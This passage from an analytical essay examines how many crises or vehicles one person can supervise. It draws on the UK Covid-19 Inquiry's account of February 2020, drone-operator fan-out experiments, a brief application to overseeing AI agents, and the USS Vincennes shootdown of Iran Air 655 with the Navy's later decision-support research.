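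The gap matters more because of Reynolds's position. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 October 2023* (2023), he says that he had worked with Johnson since July 2019 and became his principal private secretary that autumn. Few people were better placed to decide what reached the prime minister. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's most powerful adviser, had less formal authority than his reputation suggested. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he said that people wrongly called him the chief of staff, and that even a Downing Street chief of staff cannot give an official an order. A prime minister who depends on others to choose his reading needs someone whose job clearly includes noticing what is missing.

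The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) asked for important messages about Covid from January 2020 to February 2022, but about 5,000 WhatsApp messages from Johnson's old phone, from the end of January to June 2020, were missing. He said he did not know the exact reason. Messages that other people kept fill some of the gap. An absence of emails does not prove that nobody mentioned the virus to him, and on 18 February he spoke by telephone to Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, about the outbreak.

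Johnson did not chair COBR until 2 March, which was not strange in itself. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that early in a crisis the minister from the department most involved often takes the chair, and the prime minister steps in when he or she thinks it necessary. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had led on the virus since January. The institute still thought it fair to ask how quickly Johnson had taken charge. Delegating to Hancock was a sensible way to follow the virus alongside everything else, as long as someone told Johnson when it had become too big for one department.

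### Distraction, reassurance and missing data

Hallett's second report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the *Module 2 Report*, was published in November 2025. In her statement on it, she called February 2020 "a lost month" and said that the crisis had needed leadership from the very top. According to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, she found that Johnson had failed to appreciate how serious the virus was, believed it would amount to nothing and was distracted by other government business. She also blamed misleading assurances that the country was ready.

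The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* attributes the assurances to the health department. They stemmed partly from the earlier neglect of pandemic planning. Hancock told the Inquiry that learning of the readiness board had reassured him because it meant there was "a resourced structure to make it happen", but the board had gone a year without meeting. Anyone who took its existence as evidence of progress and then told the prime minister that Britain had good plans would have misled him unintentionally.

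According to the same summary, decision-makers did not appreciate how far the virus was spreading undetected, because the country had little testing capacity and poor surveillance. An official who had briefed Johnson on each of the ten days would have reported nine confirmed cases at the beginning and 13 at the end. It became clear only by 13 March that the true number of infections was several times higher than earlier estimates.

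That does not entirely excuse the government's response in February. According to Hallett's statement, all four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus, with very significant loss of life, and it had become clear that the system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate. Even without an accurate count of infections, a prime minister who had taken an interest could have asked how many tests the country could do in a day and what it would cost to do ten times as many.

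The leaders of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were not negotiating with the EU or reshuffling Johnson's cabinet, but Hallett found that they too had failed to see the danger and act in time. If distraction had been the main cause, they should have done noticeably better. The comparison is weak, because she also found that they relied too heavily on London to lead, so distraction there could have slowed all four governments. But it suggests that shared mistakes about readiness and the spread of the virus mattered at least as much as the demands on Johnson's time.

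Optimism and distraction are also hard to tell apart. A leader who expects a virus to come to nothing will spend the day on other things, and his calendar will look the same as that of a leader who is worried but has no time. On this evidence, divided attention was probably one cause of the slow start, but not the only one. Brexit may have done more harm by delaying pandemic plans in 2019 than by occupying Johnson in February 2020.

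### The figure of 23,000 deaths

News coverage of Hallett's second report often highlighted a figure of 23,000 deaths. This is a modelled estimate of how many fewer people would have died in England up to 1 July 2020 if the mandatory lockdown had started on 16 March instead of 23 March. By 16 March Johnson had already been chairing meetings on the virus for two weeks, so the figure does not measure the effect of inattention in February.

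The figure matches an estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021). They fitted a model of transmission to data on hospital admissions, deaths and infections, then simulated an earlier lockdown. In the simulation, deaths in the first wave fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. The effect is so large because infections were multiplying quickly, so each day of delay added more than the day before.

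Nobody has made a similar estimate for February. More urgency that month might have led to more tests or earlier advice to stay at home, or it might have changed nothing until the hospitals began to fill. Hallett thinks earlier restrictions could have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, but she gives no figure for this.

### From a whiteboard to a dashboard

When Johnson did turn to the pandemic, Downing Street had few ways to show him what was happening. Cummings told a parliamentary committee in May 2021 that the data system in mid-March 2020 consisted largely of Simon Stevens, the head of NHS England, reading out figures from intensive care units while Cummings wrote them on a whiteboard and did the multiplication on his phone. Cummings was by then a bitter critic of Johnson and Hancock, but here he was describing his own work.

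The government had a better system within weeks. *The power of data in a pandemic*, a government blog post of 28 March 2020 by Matthew Gould, Indra Joshi and Ming Tang, described a new NHS data store. The store combined records that hospitals and other services had held separately, such as the number of occupied beds, the capacity of emergency departments and calls to the NHS helpline. The technology companies Palantir and Faculty helped to build dashboards from it for ministers and officials. In Downing Street, officials used a daily dashboard at a morning meeting where Johnson and a small group of ministers, advisers and scientists reviewed the response. The public saw similar charts of transport use, confirmed cases, patients in hospital and deaths at the televised briefings.

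These simple decision-support tools were an improvement by Simon's test, because a minister who could see the number of free ventilators no longer had to telephone several people to ask. They also gave everyone at the meeting the same patient numbers, and discussions about what to do went faster when nobody had to argue about those numbers first.

But the most reliable figures on the dashboard lagged behind infections. People usually reached hospital a week or more after infection, and those who died did so about two or three weeks after infection. A chart of hospital patients on 23 March therefore mostly reflected infections from the first half of the month. In Endsley's terms, the dashboard helped with perception of a situation that had already changed, but projecting what would happen still required a model and a guess about how people would behave.

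Confirmed cases should have provided earlier warning, but on 12 March the government had stopped testing most people outside hospital. After that, the number of recorded cases depended heavily on who could get a test. If the number of tests doubled, recorded cases could rise while infections were falling. Care homes were another gap, and the daily figures did not include deaths in all settings until 29 April. The Office for National Statistics then began testing a random sample of households, which included people who were not ill and had not asked for a test. On 14 May, when the first wave was well past its peak, it published its first full estimate, that 148,000 people in England had the virus at any one time, with a range from 94,000 to 222,000.

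No one compared the government's decisions with and without the dashboard, so its effect on them is unknown. But it could not have helped in the ten days after 14 February. Software of the same quality would have shown a dozen cases and some empty hospital beds, which would have reassured a reader who already hoped for the best. Tests would have been the most useful investment at that time.

### New committees for long crises

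In March 2020 the government set up four groups of ministers to manage the pandemic, for health, other public services, the economy and international matters. Even a single crisis was too much for one committee. By June it had replaced the four groups with two committees. Johnson chaired Covid-S, which handled strategy, and Gove usually chaired Covid-O, which handled operations. Covid-O could settle how a rule would work in airports or schools without using the prime minister's time, and refer only the hardest questions upwards.

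The April 2025 edition of the *Amber Book*, the Cabinet Office's guide to managing crises in central government, made this part of standard practice. Each crisis has a lead department, which normally runs the response from its own building and uses COBR when it needs to involve other departments. In a long crisis, separate committees for strategy and operations can take over from COBR.

The argument for lead departments is that the centre of government has too little capacity to manage everything itself. Marcus Bell, a Cabinet Office official responsible for equality policy, described this problem in his own field in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 13 July 2023* (2023). He said that every policy had an equality side and that a small central unit could not properly manage all of them, so it left most to departments and concentrated on a few priorities. The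 same reasoning applies to emergencies. The environment department can handle a flood while the health department handles an outbreak, and the prime minister need only follow both in outline.

Hallett recommended in 2024 that the government abandon the model in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and put the Cabinet Office in charge of those. A pandemic closes schools, borders and businesses, and the health department has no authority over any of them. Her objection is strong, but central leadership has a drawback that she had also described, which is that no-deal planning had crowded out pandemic planning in the Cabinet Office. If the Cabinet Office must lead on every very large emergency, the same few officials will have to handle two at once.

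The new committees would also not have solved the problem of February 2020. Britain already had lead departments for the virus and the floods, but the health department's problem did not become the prime minister's when it should have. Separate committees save a leader's time once he is engaged with a crisis, but they can't tell him when to get involved. Two long crises would presumably mean two strategy committees, with the same person as the natural chair of both.

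The government responded to Hallett's second report in March 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), a public dashboard last updated on 27 November 2026, tracks what the government has done about the Inquiry's recommendations. It shows progress on the recommendations, but only an exercise that included both a pandemic and a second emergency, or real emergencies of that kind, could show whether ministers can now follow both at once.

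The government's published guidance on artificial intelligence is mostly about office work in general. In January 2025 the government announced a set of tools for civil servants that included Redbox, named after the case that holds a minister's papers. Redbox could summarise documents and help draft briefings. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* followed in February. One of its ten principles is that people should keep meaningful control at the right stages, but a crisis team must still work out which stages those are when a minister has ten minutes to read. An AI summary might have shortened Johnson's reading in a busy week, but according to the Inquiry's evidence, his red box in mid-February 2020 contained nothing about the virus.

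## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Engineers who study drones can test how many things one person can follow at once. They put a person in front of a screen, add another vehicle, and record how long problems go unattended and what goes wrong. Nobody can run a similar test on February 2020 to see whether Boris Johnson would have turned to the virus sooner without the floods or the reshuffle. Armed forces and aircraft makers have paid for much of the drone research because operators are expensive. In 2007 the Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each still needed a crew of two.

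Published figures for how many vehicles one person can handle range from one to more than a hundred. A short formula explains much of that range.

### The fan-out formula

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed calculating fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise, from two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to find and fix the problem.

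Suppose a drone can fly safely by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to deal with 120 / 20 = 6 others. Counting the original drone as well makes seven. In general,

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An operator could supervise at most seven of these drones, and only under perfect conditions. The operator would be busy for all 140 of every 140 seconds, and each drone would have to need help exactly when the operator finished with the previous one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed much worse. In this example, five drones are enough to keep the operator busy more than 70 percent of the time.

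Cummings and Mitchell also pointed out that a drone in trouble often has to wait. The operator may be busy with another drone, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. They added both delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies this to the same drone, with a neglect time of 120 seconds throughout.

| Situation | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
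|---|---|---|---|
| No waits | 20 seconds | 0 | 7 |
| 10 seconds until the operator is free and 10 more to notice the problem | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 |
| A tool halves the interaction time | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 5 |
| The tool also leaves the operator 10 seconds of catching up | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 |

Halving the operator's work adds only one drone, because the waits are as long as before. The operator may also need time to find out what the software has been doing with a drone, and in the last row that time cancels the entire gain. A better autopilot would help more. If it doubled the neglect time to 240 seconds and changed nothing else in the second row, fan-out would go back up to seven.

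The waiting term is a rough penalty for delay. When one drone waits because the operator is working on another, the operator loses no time, but the formula counts the wait as lost time. Waits also grow with the number of drones, so a figure measured with four may be wrong for eight. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result only as an upper limit on how many drones a person could control.

### Most of the waiting came from not noticing

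To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated attack drones on a mission against enemy air defenses. Nine of the 12 were officers or officer cadets, and nine had some pilot experience. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to change the plan when new threats or targets appeared and, in most versions of the experiment, to arm and fire the weapons. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

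Drones waited an average of 35 seconds for an operator who was busy with another drone and 264 seconds for an operator to notice a problem. Waiting for an operator to notice made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the calmer session and 72 percent in the busier one. Cummings and Mitchell put the times from the busier session into both formulas. Counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which version of a scheduling tool the operators had.

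The 36 percent fall came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Operators still had to change routes when something unexpected happened. Although they had much less to do than operators using the other versions, they overlooked drones that needed a new plan.

The researchers calculated these percentages from measured times. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment didn't test whether operators could cope with six but not seven. Only three people used each version of the tool. When a drone had a problem and the operator wasn't working on anything else, the researchers inferred that the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Someone who was thinking about the problem before touching the mouse would have been counted as not noticing it.

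Even if the true share is a good deal lower than 63 percent, the result matters for crises. In this experiment, problems the operator didn't realize needed attention did more harm than known problems waiting their turn. People tend to picture an overloaded leader as having a backlog of known problems. Johnson's apparent ten days without notes on the virus look more like a failure to recognize that a problem needed attention.

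### A scheduling aid that took over the schedule

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, appears to be a second account of the same experiment, and it reports a more surprising result about the four versions of the tool. The simplest version was a text table of when each drone should reach its targets. Another showed the same information as a colored timeline. A third added the automated firing to the timeline.

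The remaining version used the timeline, searched the next 15 minutes for moments when several drones would need attention at once, and highlighted these bottlenecks. It then recommended a way to relieve each one, such as rescheduling a strike. Operators had to request any delay to a strike because other forces depended on the timing. These requests almost always succeeded when made 15 minutes ahead, but never at the last moment.

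In the calmer session, all four versions worked about equally well. In the busier one, the three people with predictions and recommendations scored lowest. The other three groups, including the three people with a plain table of text, did not differ reliably from each other.

The operators' recorded actions suggest why. Those who had the predictions tended to request more delays, and in spare moments they concentrated on possible bottlenecks far ahead while drones that needed immediate help went without it. A bottleneck predicted five minutes ahead was very likely to happen and one predicted 15 minutes ahead was much less likely, but the display did not show this difference. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely. Each recommendation also dealt with only one conflict, so accepting it could create another later.

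With only three people in the group, one weak performer could have pulled the average down. The difference in delay requests also fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the explanation is plausible, and it holds even if most of the software's predictions were reasonable. The software gave people more decisions to make, about events that might never happen, when they were least able to handle them, so it failed Simon's test by producing more information than it absorbed.

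Later experiments indicate that the design of such tools matters a lot. In 2007 Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee reported two further attempts to help drone operators with their schedules. The results were mixed, but advice about a local part of the schedule worked better than advice about the whole schedule. Similarly, a warning that two meetings clash this afternoon is probably more useful to a prime minister than a chart of every possible clash this month.

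Some operators in the original experiment reached a point where they could no longer keep up. One concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to supervise all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area. He eventually sent two drones home, but too late to save the mission. Two cases are weak evidence, but setting aside some of the work early seems to have been the better choice. A minister can do the same only if someone else can take over the neglected crisis or if it can wait.

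### Watching fifteen drones, controlling three

The number of vehicles one operator can supervise depends most on what the operator has to do for each one. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of simulations with experienced military drone operators that produced two very different numbers. In the five-person study of supervision, the operators watched readings such as the state of the engine and the communication link, and spotted faults, but did not have to use the drones for anything.

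At first the operators checked 13 readings for each of five drones against a paper list. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators were exhausted within an hour. The designers then showed all the drones at once, with a warning whenever a reading was abnormal. Each check then took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. The designers later reduced each drone to a few symbols, and then to one icon on a map. After these changes, the same operators could supervise about 15 drones. With one of these displays, they felt they were losing control when the 17th drone arrived.

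The next improvement let operators open a graph showing how a reading had changed over time, which helped them find the cause of a fault. Finding the cause had taken 13 minutes on average, and now took less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases. But operators managed fewer drones than before, only ten, because they spent more of their time investigating. Both displays were useful for different purposes, and judging them only by the number of drones would have meant rejecting the one that helped operators understand what was happening.

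The same five people tried each new display in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the gain from five drones to 15.

Controlling drones was much harder than supervising them. Porat and colleagues asked ten operators to use three drones each to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven gave up before the end. In a later study, operators with supporting tools could handle three drones, but all three were watching the same building. They missed about 3 percent of the vehicles that came or went, compared with 1 percent for teams of three people with a drone each. With four drones, operators working alone felt lost, and some ignored one of the four.

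The two studies of three drones differed in both the tools and the task, so either or both could explain the different results. Still, an operator can combine three views of one building into a single picture, but can't do that with views of a guarded building, a moving car and a beach. The teams took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with three and a half for one person, and reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent. Giving each crisis to a different official creates similar work, since the officials must keep each other informed.

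### How much the machine does

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine sets of results from earlier experiments and found that one operator could handle between one and 12 vehicles. People who had to navigate the drones themselves could generally handle one or two. Operators handled four or five when software proposed plans and waited for approval, and eight to 12 only when software did most of the navigation or acted by itself unless the operator objected.

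The 12 vehicles were Tomahawk cruise missiles. A missile flies fast in one direction and has little spare fuel for a change of plan, so its operator has little to do beyond choosing a target. The high count reflects this light workload as well as the operators' skill or the software's quality. The comparison is also less reliable because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues estimated each study's level of automation afterward, and most of the original researchers had judged only by observation that performance was acceptable.

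More automation can also allow mistakes that an operator has no time to catch. In the 2003 war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system fired unless an operator vetoed it within about 15 seconds, and the operators had confusing displays and too little training. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, people with automated firing answered questions about current events better than the others did. They also destroyed more wrong targets than people who used the timeline or the predictions, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

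### Where performance stops rising

The number of vehicles one operator can supervise also depends on what the researcher counts as success. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people send two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. The participants had eight minutes before the maze "blew up" with anything still inside. To pick up each object, they had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining a video image.

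The number of objects collected rose as teams grew to six robots, then leveled off. Teams of six and eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, though they went deeper into the maze to get them. They also lost more robots when time ran out. The best team size was therefore between four and six robots, with four the better choice if keeping robots matters more than collecting objects. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as the number of robots increased.

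The experiment was a fair test of the fan-out formula, which is a good guide to what affects capacity but did not predict capacity very well. When the formula left out waits, its predictions rose with the number of robots a person had, so observing someone with two robots gave a much lower capacity than observing someone with eight. When it included waits, its predictions were fairly steady but fell below the four to six robots that people managed, even though Cummings and Mitchell meant the figure as an upper limit.

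One reason the predictions are unsteady is that neglect time depends on the operator as well as the machine. People supervising two robots had time to interfere and often changed a robot's route before it reached its goal, while people supervising eight left the robots alone for longer. Leaders with a single crisis may well meddle in the same way. If so, adding a second crisis would harm their handling of the first less than dividing their hours between the two would suggest.

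### Emergencies on several aircraft at once

Averages don't show what happens when several things go wrong at once. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, McGuire and Monarrez (2021) at the Naval Postgraduate School had operators manage up to four simulated ScanEagles, which are small surveillance drones. The aircraft had engine failures, uncontrolled climbs and other emergencies. In one scenario, all four had a serious emergency, and the operator had to decide which to save first.

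Five of the six operators let a drone enter prohibited airspace when they managed more than one. Some drones collided, and operators misdiagnosed some faults and missed others. They said they struggled to handle two or more errors at once and to avoid tunnel vision while dealing with one. Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were larger whenever they had more than one drone. McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not ready to control several aircraft.

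The experiment tested six people in deliberately severe scenarios, so it can't establish a general limit. Someone who would lose control of two failing ScanEagles might be able to supervise four working ones all day. But the experiment resembles concurrent crises more closely than most of the others do, because everything needed attention at once and moving one aircraft could endanger another.

NASA researchers have found a similar problem at a more ordinary workload. They studied people who might supervise delivery drones or air taxis, the magazine Aerospace America reported. Operators in simulations consistently said they could not monitor several vehicles at once and would need automation for the routine parts. When they were shown still pictures of a screen with ten aircraft, they worried that watching so many would leave too little attention for the rest of the display. The researchers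 concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and would probably need a new display.

A consultant quoted in the article took this to mean that more than four would be a problem. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, was more careful, saying the number depends on what the operator has to do. His caution seems right, since the concern about ten came from opinions of still pictures and not from anyone's performance. An earlier NASA trial involved just two aircraft, one real and one simulated. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) reports lessons from the trial, including that the operator needed to know more about whichever aircraft was not in focus. It also recommends that the software make operators confirm which aircraft they have selected before sending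 any command, which suggests that an operator can confuse one task with another even when there are only two.

### One commander and more than a hundred robots

The highest number comes from OFFSET, a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence is from a field exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for training. A commander in a virtual-reality headset sent flying drones and small ground vehicles to search buildings, find simulated enemies and secure a target. The largest deployment whose makeup they describe had 140 physical vehicles and 60 virtual ones.

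The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. On the day officials came to watch, the commander began with a plan of eight tactics, and 74 physical vehicles went out in the first 35 minutes, so he was following something closer to eight activities than 74 vehicles.

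Adams and colleagues measured heart rate, breathing, posture and speech to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. About 3 percent of the roughly 12,000 estimates exceeded the overload threshold, and the longest continuous stretch of overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. On the day visitors came, more than half of the overload occurred while they were watching, when the commander tried to clear blocked vehicles manually instead of giving them time to resolve the blockage on their own.

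The researchers could not measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker, so they filled in average values from a model of another task. This is a serious gap, since one of the commanders considered vision the largest part of his work. If watching the swarm was the main source of workload, the estimates could have missed some of the moments when workload was highest.

Both commanders had also helped to develop the system, and each used it for several hours a week. Other people prepared the plans, monitored safety and changed the batteries. A lost vehicle cost a few thousand dollars at most, and the commander could usually leave a blocked one alone for a while. The trial is good evidence that two experts could direct a large swarm under these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how many robots either could have looked after individually.

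The table shows how differently these studies defined the task.

| Study | Vehicles per person | What the person did | Main limit on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porat and colleagues, supervision | About 15 | Watched for faults | Five operators, who also gained practice |
| Porat and colleagues, control | 3 | Directed drones and cameras | Needed supporting tools and one shared scene |
| Crandall and Cummings | 4 to 6 | Sent robots to collect objects | Independent tasks in a simulation |
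| McGuire and Monarrez | Fewer than 2 for most operators | Handled emergencies | Six operators and severe scenarios |
| Adams and colleagues | More than 100 | Gave orders to groups | Two commanders who had helped to develop the system |

### Overseeing AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to a person who oversees several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software or gathering reports. Suppose an agent can work alone for an hour and its output takes ten minutes to check. If there is no waiting, its fan-out is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7. A better agent that works alone for ten hours but whose output takes 100 minutes to check has the same fan-out. Working alone for longer raises fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than working time.

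These figures are invented, and problems with real agents can be harder to notice than problems with drones, which affects the waiting term. A supervisor can see on a map that a drone has stopped moving, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may go on producing plausible work, so the supervisor has no obvious reason to look. The time before anyone notices a problem with an agent could easily be longer than all the other terms put together.

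### From vehicles to crises

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues saw a parallel between supervising drones and military command more generally, since both require a person to divide attention among competing demands under time pressure. They also suspected that differences between tasks might limit people more than the number of tasks. Nearly all the experiments used identical vehicles, and no one has measured a neglect time or an interaction time for a head of government, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how many crises a leader can follow. Working through it is still useful for seeing where the comparison between operators and leaders holds and where it fails.

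The analogy between vehicles and crises holds best for delegation. A leader's neglect time depends mostly on how long subordinates can act well without new instructions, and it can be long and then suddenly drop to zero. Galbraith went a week without a telegram from Washington during the war between China and India, so by this measure the war needed very little of Kennedy's attention. India's later request for fighter squadrons would have needed his attention at once.

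The number of crises a leader can follow also depends on how much attention each one needs. Suppose a flood needs an hour of a minister's attention and can then go three hours without it, while a hostage crisis needs an hour and can then go only one. The flood takes up a quarter of the minister's time and the hostage crisis takes up half. In perfect conditions, the minister could follow four floods, two hostage crises, or two floods and one hostage crisis.

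The comparison is weakest when a problem grows while unattended. In the fan-out formula, a late response adds waiting time but no extra work. Fires, bank runs and epidemics usually need more work the longer they go unattended. In the earlier example, two ten-second waits reduced fan-out to four. If every second of waiting also added half a second of work, the interaction time would rise to 30 seconds and fan-out would fall to 120 / (30 + 20) + 1 = 3.4, or three whole drones. Each longer interaction would then keep the other drones waiting longer, which would add to their work too. A leader close to the limit could quickly lose control of several crises after a single delay.

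Links between crises can raise or lower the number a leader can follow. Crandall and Cummings explicitly assumed that their robots had independent tasks, so helping one did no harm to another. This is not true of crises that need the same air defenses. But two crises with a common cause may need only one decision. For example, an official who learns that a single flaw caused two network failures can order the same repair for both. The operators with three drones around one building had a similar advantage. Tools that show how crises are connected could therefore help more than tools that speed up the work on each one separately, although none of these experiments tested that.

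## Better displays and more information for commanders: warship and firefighting experiments

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, had several different jobs at once, whereas most of the drone operators had several copies of one job. His ship was in a gun battle with at least two groups of small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. He had tactical command of two other warships, his helicopter had come under fire, and an Iranian patrol plane was flying about 60 miles to the west, well placed to direct an attack. One of his two guns had stopped working. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and loose gear fell in the combat information center, the ship's crisis room.

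Four minutes after the *Vincennes* opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) estimates that the captain, William Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

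### What the ship recorded and what the crew reported

The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the radar picture and every button that operators pressed, so investigators could compare what the consoles showed with what people said. The last column of the table combines reports made during the engagement with the ship's written account from later that day.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports |
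|---|---|---|
| Identity | An ordinary civilian transponder code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing, and at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending, and at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the center | Veering into an attack position |

The misidentification began with a small mistake in using the device that read transponder codes. The device covered one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then left the device pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew toward the ship. The code it picked up probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared once, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner, but the operator announced a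 possible F-14 and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on a large shared screen. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. He feared his superiors would forget the aircraft because of the gunboats, so he spoke up whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting. The air-defense officer passed the reports on to Rogers without checking the read-out in front of him. Rogers's own display was set to show the gunboats.

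A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously changed the evidence to fit. The investigators also considered that he might have read out the range, which really was falling, and that he or his listeners confused it with altitude. It is difficult to choose between the two explanations because the medical team arrived after the formal hearings had ended and nobody had measured stress on the day.

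One supervisor also misremembered the aircraft's altitude afterward, placing it at 7,800 feet just before the missiles hit. According to the recordings, it passed that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain decided it was no threat and turned his attention to the patrol plane. Two of his crew thought the first aircraft was an Iranian airliner. The *Sides* was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of overload. But it suggests that people with similar radar data and less to worry about could reach a better answer.

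### How much the display mattered

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role in the incident. He found that Aegis had worked as designed, and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. But the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers mainly used could not show live altitude, so anyone who wanted it had to look at a separate read-out or ask. Fogarty recommended a study of stress on the crews of Aegis ships and an option to show altitude on the large screens.

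Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited a mock-up of the system and wrote that a captain should have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected the Navy to modify the displays and give operators psychological tests.

The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated radio warnings and could have attacked from its true height. (The airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and two air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.)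 If Crowe was right, a better display would have removed only one of several reasons to fire.

Their opinions about blame are less trustworthy than the recordings. Both men found that Rogers had acted correctly, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

### The Navy's prototype display

The stress study became a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes it as a joint effort by a Navy systems center in San Diego and a training center in Orlando. The San Diego researchers worked on a display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the ship in combat.

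They started with how these officers decide. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite an analysis in which 87 percent of the exchanges about what was happening involved matching events to a familiar pattern. In another 12 percent, officers put together a story to explain the evidence. In 94 percent of cases, they chose a response by recognizing which rule applied, and they rarely worked out a new strategy.

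Tests with existing equipment also showed the mistakes experienced officers made under pressure. They confused contact 7003 with contact 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and thought they had warned one aircraft when they had warned another. They often kept their first judgment of a contact regardless of what they learned later. The *Vincennes* crew had made at least two of these mistakes in actual combat.

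The prototype used data that the ship's systems already had. Its designers decided against heavy filtering or automated decisions. They relied extensively on subject matter experts, according to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison (1996) in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The display is easiest to understand by imagining an unidentified aircraft approaching the ship.

The aircraft first appears in a list of contacts that a simple algorithm ranks by priority. It moves up the list if it becomes more worrying, and the designers hoped this movement would draw the attention of an officer fixated on something else. When an officer selects the aircraft, a side view shows its altitude, its distance from the ship and its whole path so far. The view also marks where the aircraft could hit the ship and where the ship could hit the aircraft. A small arrow shows whether the aircraft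 is climbing or descending, which officers previously had to work out from successive numbers.

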